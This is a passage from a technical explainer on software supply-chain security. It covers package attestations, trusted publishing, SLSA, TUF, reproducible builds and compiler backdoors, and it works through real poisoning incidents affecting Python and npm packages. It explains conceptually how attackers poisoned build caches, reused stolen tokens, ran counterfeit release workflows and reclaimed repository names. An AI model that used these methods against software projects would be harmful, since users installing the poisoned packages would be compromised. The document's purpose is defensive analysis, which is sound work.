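The benefit is that the project no longer stores a publishing token. PyPI explains that a thief can use a stored token months after stealing it, even if the project never noticed the theft. A token that expires in minutes is useful only to someone inside the pipeline while it runs.

Trusted publishing protects the upload but gives the operator nothing to check afterwards. Attestations provide a record to check. On PyPI, they follow the PEP 740 standard and link each file to the repository, workflow and commit that produced it. PyPI verifies each attestation when it arrives and rejects any that fails. Most maintainers do not have to set anything up, because PyPI's official publishing component creates attestations by default for projects that use trusted publishing (Trail of Bits, *Attestations*, 2024). npm also creates them automatically.

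### Build levels and The Update Framework

SLSA's build levels rank how far an outsider can rely on a build record. At Build Level 1, a record exists. At Level 2, a hosted build service, rather than a developer's laptop, produces the artifact and signs the record. Level 3 adds isolation, which means that a build must not be able to plant files in a cache that another build uses, reach the platform's signing key, or influence the next build. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), an operator who relies on a Level 2 record trusts every developer who can influence the pipeline, while one who relies on a Level 3 record trusts the platform.

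The Update Framework, or TUF, protects updates on their way from the registry to the user. Suppose version 1.4.3 fixes a serious vulnerability, and an attacker who controls a mirror keeps offering 1.4.2. The signature on 1.4.2 is genuine, so it passes the check. Under TUF, the registry also signs its whole catalogue, using separate keys for the list of files, a snapshot of all the lists, and a timestamp that soon expires. An installer that supports TUF rejects an expired timestamp or a catalogue older than one it has already received. Several people hold the root keys offline and must sign together to replace any other key, so stealing one key is not enough to take over the system. Sigstore distributes its own root keys through TUF.

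TUF cannot protect against a poisoned release once the registry has accepted it, because the catalogue then lists it like any other release. The table gives the exact claim behind each mechanism.

| Mechanism | What a successful check establishes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signature with a known key | Someone holding the key signed this exact file | Whether a thief has the key |
| Sigstore signature | A person or pipeline with this identity signed this exact file at about this time | Who controlled the identity |
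| Trusted publishing | The upload came from a workflow matching the maintainer's registration | Who could start or change the workflow |
| PyPI attestation | The file came from this repository, workflow and commit | Whether the commit and the build were honest |
| SLSA Build Level 2 | A hosted service built the file and signed the record | Whether another build interfered |
| SLSA Build Level 3 | The service also isolated the build and kept the signing key out of its reach | Whether the source and the build instructions were honest |
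| The Update Framework | The registry currently offers this file under this name | Everything that happened before the registry accepted it |

### Who checks

PyPI rejects forged attestations at upload but accepts files that have none. An attacker with a stored token can therefore upload a file without an attestation, and only the installer can then reject it. Python's *PEP 740* makes no recommendation on whether uploads should require attestations or whether installers such as pip should verify them.

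The common installers do not verify attestations when they install a package. Python Developer Tooling Handbook's *Why pylock.toml Includes Digital Attestations* reported in the spring of 2026 that neither pip nor uv, a faster alternative to pip, did so, and there is no sign of a change since. Both compare hashes, but a matching hash does not show who published the file. npm has a command for checking signatures, but developers have to run it separately after installing. npm 12, released in July 2026, blocks install scripts and dependencies from git or remote addresses by default, according to GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026). These defaults limit what an installation can run and where it can fetch code, but they do not verify who published the package.

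pnpm, another installer for JavaScript, comes closest to automatic enforcement. It has an optional "no-downgrade" setting, described in pnpm's *Mitigating supply chain attacks*, that refuses a version with weaker publishing evidence than earlier versions had. If the gateway's pipeline published every release until now and 1.4.3 arrives without an attestation, pnpm stops the installation.

PyPI's announcement, *PyPI now supports digital attestations*, counted attestations for only 20 of the 360 most popular packages in November 2024, under 6 per cent. A package could join the count only by making a new release, so the share has almost certainly grown since, but it is unclear by how much. For npm, Commit's *Half of npm’s Top Packages Don’t Use Trusted Publishing* checked the 27 most downloaded packages in 2026 and found that about half did not use it. With a sample that small, the true share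 could be anywhere from about 30 to 70 per cent. Commit also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells package scores that take trusted publishing into account.

Installers cannot require attestations while many legitimate packages lack them, and maintainers gain little from providing attestations that no installer checks. pnpm's rule avoids this deadlock because it compares each package only with its own earlier releases.

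A verifier also needs to know which identity to expect. Anyone can create a GitHub repository and obtain a valid Sigstore signature for malware built there. The maintainers of ONNX, a library for exchanging AI models between programs, therefore tell users to name the official repository when they run the verification command. Otherwise, a successful check would show only that somebody had signed the file.

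### Ultralytics, December 2024

In December 2024, attackers released four poisoned versions of Ultralytics, a widely used Python library for recognising objects in images. These versions mined cryptocurrency on users' machines. The attackers published the first two through the project's own pipeline and the other two with a stolen token, so the case can be used to test attestations against both routes.

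The attackers planted files in a cache that the project's build used, and the build packed them into versions 8.3.41 and 8.3.42. The pipeline published both with valid attestations. Snyk's *Ultralytics AI Pwn Request Supply Chain Attack* (2024) reports that 8.3.41 stayed on PyPI for about twelve hours and 8.3.42 for one. Three days later, the attackers published 8.3.45 and 8.3.46 using an old PyPI token that nobody had revoked and the pipeline could still read. These two versions had no attestations and no corresponding activity in the source repository.

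According to Socket, William Woodruff, an engineer at Trail of Bits, which helped build PyPI's provenance signing, said that the attestations on the first compromised versions of Ultralytics were valid. He was right about the mechanism, because the project's pipeline had built those files. He was replying to Ultralytics' chief executive, who had said that the attack bypassed the signing. That mistake is easy to understand, because a user who saw a valid attestation on 8.3.41 would have expected the package to be safe.

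The attestations were more useful to the investigators. PyPI's *Supply-chain attack analysis* (2024) reports that they showed the first two versions had come through the real workflow and not from a stolen token. The malicious code therefore had to be in the repository or enter during the build, and the investigators traced it to the cache. The later versions had no attestations, which pointed just as clearly to a stolen token. An installer could have refused 8.3.45 because its attestation was missing, but none did, and the version stayed available for about eight hours.

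The old token was probably left over from before Ultralytics adopted trusted publishing. Such leftovers are hard to avoid because registries let stored tokens work alongside trusted publishing. Until September 2026, npm also allowed only one registered pipeline per package, and GitHub's *Multiple trusted publishing configurations for npm* (2026) acknowledges that projects with a second release route sometimes kept a long-lived token for it. Maintainers can now register several pipelines and tell npm to reject stored tokens, but each added pipeline is another that an attacker can try to capture.

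### The May 2026 campaign

The campaign that poisoned mistralai 2.4.6, known as Mini Shai-Hulud, started with TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries for building web applications. On May 11, 2026, attackers published 84 malicious versions of 42 TanStack packages, two per package. It took them six minutes, according to InfoQ's *TanStack Details Sophisticated npm Supply Chain Attack That Compromised 42 Packages* (2026). A worm then spread the attack to more than 170 packages.

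The compromised TanStack packages carried valid provenance. One of the project's automated workflows ran code from strangers' proposed changes with the trusted repository's own permissions. The attackers used that workflow to plant files in a build cache, and the real release workflow later loaded them. Once running inside the release, the attackers' code read the pipeline's identity token from memory and used it to publish and sign the packages. The resulting attestations named the right repository, workflow and branch, and according to SLSA, nobody could have told them from those on legitimate packages.

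Several news reports said the packages had Build Level 3 records. The SLSA project points out that npm's provenance reaches only Level 2, and argues that a Level 3 platform would have stopped the attack. The project has an interest in defending its own framework, but this argument is sound because Level 3 forbids sharing a cache in this way and keeps the signing key away from the build. But Level 3 would not have fixed the workflow that ran strangers' code, which attackers could also have used to steal other credentials. Level 3 on GitHub also requires developers to build through a shared workflow, which makes whoever controls that workflow a new target.

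mistralai 2.4.6 almost certainly had no valid provenance from Mistral's pipeline. GitLab's *Malicious dropper in mistralai 2.4.6 PyPI package* (2026) records that the project's repository contained no tag, commit or release run for this version, and that the upload bypassed the trusted-publishing pipeline. Without a run, there was no identity token with which to sign. Mistral AI's *TanStack supply chain attack affecting Mistral SDK packages* (2026) found that an infected developer's machine was involved, which fits the theft of a stored credential. The poisoned version stayed on PyPI for between two and four hours. It is not established whether the poisoned npm versions of Mistral's libraries carried attestations, but their malicious code referred to a missing file and could not run.

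The same campaign therefore produced poisoned packages that a strict provenance check would have accepted and at least one that it would have rejected. Mistral had moved its releases to trusted publishing, but its users were still exposed because their installers accepted a file that had not come through that pipeline.

### Captured accounts and throwaway branches

Attackers continued to take over pipelines throughout the summer of 2026. On June 1, someone used a compromised maintainer account to publish more than 30 poisoned npm packages belonging to Red Hat, a Linux company. Proulx (2026) explains in *Trusted Publishing, Untrusted Branch* that npm checked the name of the workflow file but accepted the file from any branch, so the attacker put a counterfeit release workflow on short-lived branches and never touched the protected main branch. The packages' provenance accurately recorded those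 branches, but nobody compared them with the branch that real releases came from.

A maintainer can close this gap with the optional environment setting, by registering an environment and letting only the main branch use it. Arrange Act Assert's *The trusted publishing setting that would have blocked the npm snapshot-branch attacks* notes that npm does not check the branch by default.

On August 4, an attacker with control of a maintainer's GitHub account pushed malicious code directly to the main branch of keyv, a storage library with about 127 million weekly downloads. The normal pipeline signed and published it. Within hours a worm had spread to more than 1,280 packages, largely by stealing publishing tokens from automated build machines. The SC Media opinion column *Inside the fourth wave of the Shai-Hulud npm worm* argues that the industry adopted a check on custody and then treated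 it as proof of intent.

In a smaller case from September, an attacker compromised the npm package for a server that gives AI agents access to tools. Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign* reports that the attacker used the maintainer's account for 105 minutes. The attacker changed the workflow so that any push to the main branch would start a release, then released a version that opened a remote shell when a user launched the server. That version would have passed npm's signature check. CloudSEK, the security firm that investigated the attack, wrote, "Provenance attests where an artefact was built, not whether its source was honest."

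### A repository name that changed hands

In October 2026, researchers at Bloom Security disclosed a flaw that let an attacker use trusted publishing without taking over anyone's account. npm identified a registered repository by its name, such as "example-org/gateway". If the maintainers renamed, moved or deleted the repository, an attacker could create a new one under the old name, add a workflow file with the expected filename, and receive a genuine credential for publishing the package.

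Help Net Security's *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (2026) reports that Bloom found more than 1,500 npm packages exposed in this way, with a combined total of over a million downloads a month. The researchers carried out the whole attack on a package of their own. GitHub gives every repository and owner a number that stays the same after renaming. The identity token contained both numbers, but npm did not check them. Nobody knows whether attackers used the flaw.

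Bloom reported the problem on June 6, and GitHub announced a fix on October 2. The first successful release from a registered pipeline now ties the registration to the repository's permanent identity, and unused registrations expire after 48 hours. GitHub's statement is unclear on whether the fix covers older registrations that had already published releases. Bloom adds that npm's registrations for GitLab, another code host, have the same weakness.

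A release published through the flaw carries valid provenance that names the attacker's repository, so Help Net Security advises users to compare this name with the one they expect. This works if the user expects the project's current name, but an operator who wrote down the old name before the project moved would find an exact match, because the attacker's repository has that name. Comparing the permanent number avoids the problem.

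### A verification policy for the gateway

An operator can turn these cases into a list of conditions that every gateway release must meet before installation. Suppose the gateway's maintainers release from the main branch of example-org/gateway with a workflow called release.yml. The operator confirms this from the project's own documentation and from the attestations of several earlier releases, and then requires that:

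- the release has a valid attestation, as earlier ones did;
- the publisher is GitHub Actions;
- the source repository is example-org/gateway, with the same permanent number as before;
- the workflow is release.yml;
- the run started from the main branch;
- the run finished successfully.

The table applies these rules to five ways of publishing a poisoned release. The entries are inferred from how each attack worked, since nobody enforced such rules at the time.

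| Rule | Stored token (Ultralytics, later versions) | Reclaimed repository name (Bloom's test) | Counterfeit workflow on a side branch (Red Hat) | Malicious commit on main (keyv) | Poisoned build cache (TanStack) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Valid attestation | Refused | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Publisher | Refused | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Repository name | Refused | Accepted if the policy has the old name | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
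| Repository number | Refused | Refused | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Workflow file | Refused | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted |
| Branch | Refused | Accepted | Refused | Accepted | Accepted |
| Successful run | Refused | Accepted | Accepted | Accepted | Refused |

A malicious release uploaded with a stolen token fails every check on publisher, repository, workflow and branch, because it did not come from a pipeline run. But if an attacker commits to the main branch of the real repository and waits for the real workflow to run, the resulting release will pass them all.

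Only the last rule would have caught the TanStack packages, and partly by luck. The release runs failed because a test step detected a problem, but by then the attackers' code had already published the packages. According to SLSA, standard verification tools do not check whether a run succeeded, but an alert for packages published from failed runs would have exposed the attack within minutes. An attacker whose code let the tests pass would not trigger that alert.

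The policy can also require evidence about the source. SLSA's newer Source Track records how a commit entered the repository, including whether the project required a review and who took part. Requiring a second person's review would have blocked a release like keyv's if the attacker had only one account. It might not have stopped the October attack on LiteLLM, because the attacker held tokens for several accounts.

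Strict rules also block legitimate releases. *Trust policy downgrades*, from the documentation of aube, another JavaScript installer, lists innocent reasons for missing evidence: a maintainer may publish a fix for an old version by hand, bypass the usual workflow, or automate releases for one major version but not another. Projects also rename workflows and move repositories. The operator then has to check the change with the maintainers and update the policy, which takes more time than most small teams give to a dependency.

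Some illustrative numbers show how much a refusal means. Suppose that 60 per cent of poisoned releases come from stored tokens and lack an attestation, while only 1 legitimate release in 200 lacks one in projects that normally provide it. A missing attestation then multiplies the odds of poisoning by

0.6 / 0.005 = 120

and a valid one by

0.4 / 0.995 ≈ 0.4

If 1 release in 100,000 is poisoned, a missing attestation raises the probability to about 1 in 830, and a valid one lowers it to about 1 in 250,000. A missing attestation is much stronger evidence than a valid one, but a release without one is still very probably harmless. Refusing it is reasonable anyway, because the operator can stay on 1.4.2 while someone asks the maintainers what happened, and the delay usually does little harm unless 1.4.3 contains an urgent fix.

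A small operator does not have to apply all these rules on every machine. Under SLSA's proposed summary attestations, a trusted verifier checks the underlying evidence once and signs the result for others to use. An organisation can also check attestations on its own package server, and the open-source package server Pulp supports this. With either arrangement, someone still has to write down which publisher, repository and branch to expect.

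### Fewer routes and a lasting record

Signing makes some attacks harder, even though it doesn't show the intent behind a release. If projects stop storing upload tokens and installers accept releases only from the expected publisher, an attacker can no longer distribute a release by stealing a token from a laptop. The attacker has to get into the project's pipeline, or into an account that can change it, and act while a release runs. According to SLSA, even Level 2 provenance exposes an impostor package, because its publisher cannot produce a record from the genuine repository.

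The hijacked pipelines of 2026 could mean that signing has failed, but they could equally mean that it has begun to block the easier route of publishing with a stolen token, which would give attackers more reason to break into pipelines. The evidence doesn't settle the matter. LiteLLM's March releases and mistralai 2.4.6 both came from outside the pipeline that same year, so attackers had not given up on stolen credentials. They had little need to, because most installers checked nothing.

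Publishing through the pipeline also leaves traces the attacker cannot erase. In the September attack on the agent-tool server, the malware deleted itself from disk as it ran, and the poisoned version was the latest release for only 36 minutes. But the release's attestation remains in Sigstore's public log and identifies the attacker's commit. The attacker changed the release workflow's trigger 14 minutes before rewriting the workflow to publish unattended. CloudSEK recommends an alert on any change to a release workflow's trigger, which would give maintainers a chance to intervene.

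These records help only if someone reads them. The evidence was public as soon as the pipeline signed the release, but when CloudSEK published its findings on September 20, eleven days after the attack, neither the maintainer nor the main vulnerability databases had issued a warning.

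## Reproducible builds and independent rebuilding

An attestation names the source that a release pipeline built, but it doesn't let an outsider confirm that the artifact contains only what that source produces. Someone who repeats the build on another machine can confirm it, provided the build is reproducible. The artifact must then depend on nothing except three inputs:

artifact = Build(source, instructions, environment)

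The build environment covers the operating system, the compiler and the exact version of every package the build uses. If all three inputs are the same, two honest builds produce bit-for-bit identical files.

For gateway 1.4.3, a rebuilder with no connection to the project fetches the tagged commit, recreates the original environment, runs the build and computes the hash of the resulting wheel. If the hash matches that of the wheel on PyPI, the rebuilder can sign a statement confirming the match. According to Reproducible Builds (2026), a project that promotes the method across free software, the purpose is to let several third parties reach a consensus on whether a build was compromised. The tool repro-threshold already enforces such a consensus on Debian, a widely used version of Linux. It intercepts each download and, in the project's demonstration, requires signed confirmation from two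 independent rebuilders before the installation can continue.

An attacker who has compromised the gateway's pipeline would also have to compromise the rebuilders. If there are two rebuilders, each with a 1 per cent chance of being compromised, and success against one doesn't help against the other, the chance of compromising both is 1 in 10,000. This calculation doesn't apply to two rebuilders that use the same infected compiler, because they are not independent.

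### What a match and a mismatch are worth

A match between the published package and an independent rebuild is strong evidence against tampering during the build or upload, because a build from clean source would not contain the attacker's additions. It is not evidence against a malicious commit, which would be included in both copies.

How much a mismatch means depends on how often honest releases fail to match. Let r be the share of legitimate releases that a rebuilder can reproduce exactly. A release poisoned during the build almost never matches, so a mismatch multiplies the odds of this kind of poisoning by about

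1 / (1 − r)

If r is 12 per cent, the factor is 1.1, and a mismatch is practically useless as evidence. The factor rises to 50 when r is 98 per cent and to 1,000 when r is 99.9 per cent. If 1 in 100,000 releases is poisoned, as in the earlier illustration, a factor of 50 raises the probability to about 1 in 2,000. That is still low, but a mismatch also gives an investigator two files to compare.

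A high r also matters to anyone who wants to install only confirmed packages, because repro-threshold requires every dependency to pass too. If 93 per cent of packages are reproducible and failures are independent, an application with 50 dependencies has about a 3 per cent chance of passing (0.93⁵⁰). If 99.9 per cent are reproducible, the chance is 95 per cent. Real failures cluster in certain languages and tools, so some applications would do much better than this and others worse.

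### Harmless differences and their remedies

Most builds were never designed to be repeatable, and they pick up details of the machine and the moment.

| Cause | How it changes the artifact | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Timestamps | The build writes the current time into a program or archive | Set SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH, a variable that tools can read instead of the clock |
| File order | The operating system may list a folder's files in any order | Sort the list before packing |
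| Permissions | The archive stores file permissions that follow the builder's own settings | Write fixed values |
| Paths | The compiler records the folder in which it ran | Build in a fixed folder or strip the path |
| Language and time zone | Dates and sorted lists come out differently | Fix both settings |
| Randomness | A tool chooses random names or identifiers | Fix the seed, or compute the identifier from the contents |
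| Compiler and tool versions | A different version generates different code | Record the versions and install the same ones |

*Reproducible Builds in Language Package Managers* (Nesbitt, 2026) describes three tools for finding and removing such differences. The first, reprotest, builds a package repeatedly while changing the time zone, user, host name and file order, which exposes hidden assumptions in the build. The second, diffoscope, unpacks two files that should be identical, layer by layer, until it finds the difference, such as a timestamp that is Tuesday in one and Wednesday in the other. The third, strip-nondeterminism, removes varying metadata from an archive after the build.

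The last row of the table is the hardest for an outsider to fix, because the remedy depends on a record that may not exist. Debian saves a .buildinfo file listing what was on the build machine, but most language registries have no equivalent. *AROMA+* (2026), which tries to rebuild Java libraries from public source and metadata without involving their maintainers, therefore has to infer the Java toolkit version, and bases its defaults on the most popular versions.

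A change to one tool can also make thousands of packages unreproducible at once. In June 2020, the share of reproducible Python packages in Nixpkgs, a very large software collection, dropped from 96 to 6 per cent because an update to pip changed how it compiled Python files. The share had recovered by the next measurement four months later. During those months, an investigator would have learned almost nothing from a mismatch in a Python package.

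### Measured reproducibility

Benedetti, Solarin and colleagues, in *An Empirical Study on Reproducible Packaging in Open-Source Ecosystems* (2025), randomly sampled 4,000 packages from each of six ecosystems. They took the latest source from GitHub, built it with the ecosystem's standard command, and used reprotest to vary one condition at a time. They counted a package as reproducible only if no variation changed the result. They excluded Go packages from the main comparison because Go distributes a reference to the source repository and has no separate artifact to check.

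Reproducibility varied by toolchain. Every sampled package from npm and from Cargo, the package manager for Rust, was reproducible without changes because both tools write fixed values into their archives. On PyPI, 12.2 per cent of packages were reproducible, nearly all of them from projects using flit or hatch, two build tools that also write fixed values. The figure was 2.1 per cent for Maven, the main Java system, and zero for RubyGems. Timestamps alone affected 88 per cent of the PyPI packages and at least 92 per cent of those from Maven and RubyGems.

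Existing settings raised these low rates to 92.6 per cent for Maven and 97.1 per cent for RubyGems. Small patches to the packaging tools brought PyPI to 98 per cent and RubyGems to 99.9 per cent, without any maintainer changing a package. Most of the remaining failures came from custom code that packages run while they build, such as a Ruby pattern that puts the current time into the version number.

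The 98 per cent figure shows how repeatable PyPI builds could be, not how many published wheels an outsider could reproduce today. Both builds ran on one machine with the same compiler, and the researchers deliberately did not compare either with the file on the registry. They also replaced about 800 packages per ecosystem, roughly one in six of those they tried, because the repository was missing or the build failed. An outsider could not have rebuilt those packages either.

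Nixpkgs provides a stricter test. Its package manager, Nix, builds each package in isolation from a recipe that fixes every input, so a researcher can recreate a build environment from years ago. For *Does Functional Package Management Enable Reproducible Builds at Scale?* (2025), Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann rebuilt about 710,000 packages from 17 Nixpkgs snapshots and compared each with the file that the official build service had produced at the time. Between 69 and 91 per cent matched, depending on the snapshot, except for a dip in 2020. *A Decade of Software Reproducibility in the Nix Package Ecosystem* (2026), by the same team, covers a longer period, in which the rate rose from 35 per cent in 2015 to 93 per cent in 2024. Nix worked in much the same way throughout, so most of the improvement must have come from other changes, probably years of fixes to compilers and packaging tools.

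Packages written in Haskell account for 70 per cent of the failures in the latest Nixpkgs snapshot. The Haskell compiler does not always produce the same object code. Its developers have added an option that corrects this, but they leave it off by default because it slows compilation slightly. Over the decade, embedded dates explained 13 per cent of failures, and the four causes that the researchers could detect automatically together explained 19 per cent. The rest would need inspection by hand, so nobody can assume that an unexplained mismatch is only an embedded date.

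Fixes also tend to happen by accident. Malka and colleagues sampled 100 changes that had made a package reproducible, and in 93 of them the person making the change did not mention reproducibility. A later change can accidentally undo a fix without anyone noticing, unless somebody keeps testing.

Debian keeps testing its packages, and the results depend heavily on the test used. Benedetti and colleagues cite a reproducibility rate of more than 95 per cent when Debian's test service builds packages under varied conditions. They also cite a November 2024 comparison in which independent builds matched only about 30 per cent of the packages Debian distributed. The second figure is closer to what an operator needs. It has almost certainly risen, because Debian has since set up reproduce.debian.net, which rebuilds distributed packages using the .buildinfo file from the original build.

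Debian began enforcing reproducibility on May 9, 2026. According to It's FOSS's *In a Big Move to Linux Security, Debian Makes Reproducible Builds Mandatory*, Debian's software now keeps packages that fail the reproducibility check out of "testing", the branch that becomes the next release. The rule covers new packages and existing ones whose reproducibility gets worse, according to heise's *Debian 14*. A package that has never been reproducible can apparently stay. Debian also grants exceptions to maintainers who file a report explaining why they cannot fix a problem (Debian, 2026). By June, the basic container image for Debian's development branch was fully reproducible.

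| Software | What the researchers compared | Identical |
|---|---|---|
| npm and Cargo | Repeated local builds | 100% |
| PyPI | Repeated local builds | 12.2%, or 98% with patched tools |
| RubyGems | Repeated local builds | 0%, or 99.9% with patched tools |
| Maven | Repeated local builds | 2.1%, or 92.6% with changed settings |
| Nixpkgs, 2024 | New build against the official one | 93% |
| Debian, test service | Repeated builds under varied conditions | Over 95% |
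| Debian, November 2024 | New build against the distributed package | About 30% |

### Why some AI packages are harder to rebuild

Gateways and agent frameworks are mostly Python files, so their wheels are among the easiest artifacts to rebuild. The numerical libraries that run models on graphics processors (GPUs) are harder.

Such a library contains the same routines compiled for several generations of GPU, often with the chip manufacturer's compiler. A rebuilder needs the exact version of that compiler, of the ordinary C++ compiler and of dozens of other components, along with a machine powerful enough to finish the build in reasonable time. Some builds also adapt to the processor they run on, so they can produce different bytes on different machines. Malka and colleagues describe one such build, that of jaxlib, the compiled part of a Google library for numerical computing. Two packages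 that depend on jaxlib failed their tests on an older machine, probably because the downloaded copy used processor instructions that the machine lacked. They note that building jaxlib on the older machine would have avoided the failure, because the build would have adjusted to the hardware.

Some components have no public source code. Nvidia distributes many of its CUDA libraries, which GPU programs call for common operations, only as compiled files. A rebuilder can confirm that a package includes the same file Nvidia published, but has to trust Nvidia's build.

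Compiled code alone does not prevent reproducible builds. Benedetti and colleagues tested 4,000 PyPI packages with compiled extensions and found that, with patched tools, 98.4 per cent were reproducible, compared with 99.3 per cent of packages without such extensions. However, typical extensions are small pieces of C, and the test kept the compiler fixed. Neither this study nor the Nixpkgs studies gives a separate rate for GPU libraries, so the high general rates may not apply to them.

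Developers do fix individual problems. *Free software activities in September 2025* (Lamb, 2025) lists patches for llama.cpp, a popular program for running language models on ordinary computers, and for the documentation tools of AMD's GPU software.

Container images also had low rates of reproducibility in one study, Oreofe Solarin's *It's Not Just Timestamps*, as summarised by Reproducible Builds (2026). The study sampled 2,000 GitHub repositories with a Dockerfile, the list of instructions for building an image. Only 56 per cent produced an image. Of those, 2.7 per cent were reproducible without changes, and better settings raised this to about 21 per cent. A common cause of failure is a Dockerfile that installs the newest system packages, so that two builds a week apart have different contents.

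A project can avoid this by fixing every input. DevGuard, a security tool, builds its images with Nix on two platforms, GitHub's and one on German government infrastructure, and compares the hashes. Its developers argue that this protects against tampering better than provenance alone. They are right about attacks on the build, because an attacker who poisoned a cache on one platform, as in the TanStack case, would leave the other platform's image unchanged.

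### OSS Rebuild and tolerant comparison

Google's security team rebuilds packages itself instead of waiting for every maintainer to adopt reproducible settings, which would take years (Suozzo, 2025, *Introducing OSS Rebuild*). Its tool, OSS Rebuild, covers PyPI, npm and the Rust registry. It infers likely build instructions from a package's metadata, runs them in a minimal, monitored environment, and compares the result with the file on the registry. If the two agree, Google publishes a signed attestation with the instructions, which anyone can use to repeat the build. People can write instructions by hand where the automation fails, and early experiments used language models to extract them from a project's documentation.

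The comparison is "semantic", meaning that OSS Rebuild first normalises both files by removing differences known to be harmless, such as how an archive is compressed. This makes many more packages checkable, including old ones whose maintainers never thought about reproducibility. But the operator has to trust the list of ignored differences. For example, a rule that skipped every file a build tool generates would let an attacker hide code in those files.

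Malka and colleagues question whether such tolerance is needed, given that 93 per cent of Nixpkgs matches exactly. They are right about Nixpkgs, where a recipe fixes the whole build environment. But a rebuilder of a PyPI wheel usually has to guess that environment, and most PyPI tools still write the time into the archive. A tolerant comparison is therefore often the only practical one for wheels already on PyPI.

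Google's announcement mentions attestations for thousands of packages but gives no success rate, and OSS Rebuild says it rebuilds only the most popular packages in each registry. An operator who finds no attestation for gateway 1.4.3 therefore can't tell whether the wheel contains unexplained code, the automated rebuild failed, or nobody has tried to rebuild it yet. Rebuilding also takes time, and the LiteLLM releases did their damage within three hours, so a rebuild protects an operator from similar releases only if the installer waits for the result.

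### Comparing a package with its repository

An operator can run a weaker check without building the package, by unpacking the wheel, hashing each file and looking for the same hash in the repository at the tagged commit. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain* recommends this check for critical packages. According to ITmedia (2026), GMO Flatt Security used it to find the three extra files in LiteLLM 1.107.0.

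Vu and colleagues developed the method for PyPI in *LastPyMile* (2021), comparing more than 2,000 popular packages with their repositories. According to Benedetti and colleagues' summary, the differences varied widely, but most were benign. Every wheel contains metadata files that the packaging tool writes and the repository lacks. Many projects generate a file with the version number, or produce Python code from a description of a data format. Gateways often include web interfaces, which consist of JavaScript that a tool has translated and compressed from other files. A compiled extension has no counterpart in the repository, and its hash cannot show whether it came from the right source.

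An operator can remove most of these false alarms by comparing releases. If U(v) is the set of files in version v that the repository doesn't explain, the set to examine is

U(1.4.3) \ U(1.4.2)

The comparison excludes the usual metadata and generated files because both versions have them. The operator must compare files by name for this to work, because the contents of generated files change with each release. The comparison would therefore miss code that an attacker puts into a file that every release generates, or a change to a compiled extension, and only a rebuild can check those files.

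### When a rebuild confirms the wrong thing

Rebuilding from malicious source produces a malicious artifact with a matching hash. In *Attestable Build Chain*, which the June report from Reproducible Builds summarises, Muto and Suzaki argue that rebuilding also does not show that the first build used the intended tools and inputs, so it can repeat a compromised build without anyone detecting it. They propose recording which files a build actually reads, so that outsiders can verify the process as well as the result.

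Rebuilders need to check the source address as carefully as the hash, because a build record can name a lookalike repository, as LiteLLM's did in October. Even for legitimate packages, finding the exact commit behind a release is difficult enough that Benedetti and colleagues left it out of their study. Rebuilders usually assume they are using the same source as the original publisher. In another paper that Reproducible Builds lists, Dietrich and Hassanshahi examined whether this is true when Google and Oracle rebuild Java packages.

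The table shows the probable result of a rebuild for each of five attacks, with two possible sources for LiteLLM 1.107.0. The entries are inferred from how each attack worked and assume the builds were otherwise reproducible.

| Attack | Source used for the rebuild | Probable result |
|---|---|---|
| Ultralytics 8.3.41, poisoned cache | Tagged source, with an empty cache | Mismatch |
| LiteLLM 1.82.8, stolen token | No tag exists for this version | Nothing to rebuild from |
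| LiteLLM 1.107.0, captured pipeline | Official repository | Mismatch |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0, captured pipeline | Repository named in the build record | Match |
| keyv, malicious commit | Official repository | Match |
| SolarWinds, altered build | Available only inside the company | No outside check possible |

### Compilers that deceive every rebuilder

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a deeper problem in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. Suppose an attacker alters a compiler so that, whenever it compiles the program that checks passwords, it adds a backdoor password known to the attacker. Anyone reading the compiler's source would see the alteration, so the attacker also makes the compiler insert both alterations whenever it compiles its own source. Once this version is compiled, the attacker can restore the clean source. The compiled compiler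 still contains the backdoor and passes it on to each new version built with it.

Independent rebuilding doesn't detect a compromised compiler if all the rebuilders use it. Each starts from clean source and gets the same infected program, so the hashes agree. Rebuilders often share tools. In the Nixpkgs studies, the researchers downloaded the compiler and all other dependencies from the official store of prebuilt packages. This was sensible for measuring reproducibility, but a backdoor in a stored compiler would have affected both builds.

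Rebuilding the dependencies too would reduce this reliance, but one failed build can block every package that depends on it. Malka and colleagues traced such failures through the dependency graph and found that more than 90 per cent of packages could still be rebuilt in 11 of 29 snapshots. In the other 18, failed dependencies blocked an average of 36 per cent of packages, although more than half of the blocked packages depended on builds that succeeded when retried.

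David A. Wheeler answered Thompson with a test called diverse double-compiling, which he set out in full in a 2009 dissertation. Let S be the source of a compiler, A the compiled version under suspicion, and T an unrelated compiler for the same language. Write X(S) for the program that compiler X produces from S. First the tester checks that A reproduces itself, so that A(S) = A. Then the tester performs two compilations:

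B = T(S)

C = B(S)

B will not have the same bytes as A, since T generates different instructions. But if T compiled S correctly, B does what S specifies. If A is also a correct compilation of S, the two must give the same output for the same input, and in particular C must be identical to A. If A contains Thompson's backdoor, it has code that C lacks, so A and C will differ.

T can have other faults, as long as it has no hidden code that responds to S by producing the same backdoor. To defeat the test, an attacker would have to corrupt both compilers in matching ways, and the tester can choose an old or obscure T that the attacker is unlikely to have considered. Wheeler gave a formal proof and applied the test to four compilers, including GCC (the standard compiler on Linux) and a Lisp compiler with a deliberately planted backdoor, which the test exposed.

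Diverse double-compiling needs reproducible compilation, because otherwise C could differ from A by chance. A match shows only that A corresponds to S, so someone still has to read S. The tester also needs a second compiler that can handle S, which is a problem for GPU code if the manufacturer supplies the only complete compiler. For the C language, work continues on making T easier to trust. Laurent Huberdeau's recent master's thesis presents pnut, a C compiler that can be built from readable source with any standard Unix shell. Since several independent shells exist, an attacker would have to have corrupted all of them.

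### Would rebuilding have exposed xz?

It seems that independent rebuilding should have caught the xz backdoor, because the published release differed from the public repository. The malicious code was in the repository, disguised as a damaged test file. The build file that activated it was only in the release archive, the packed copy of the source that the maintainer published for each version.

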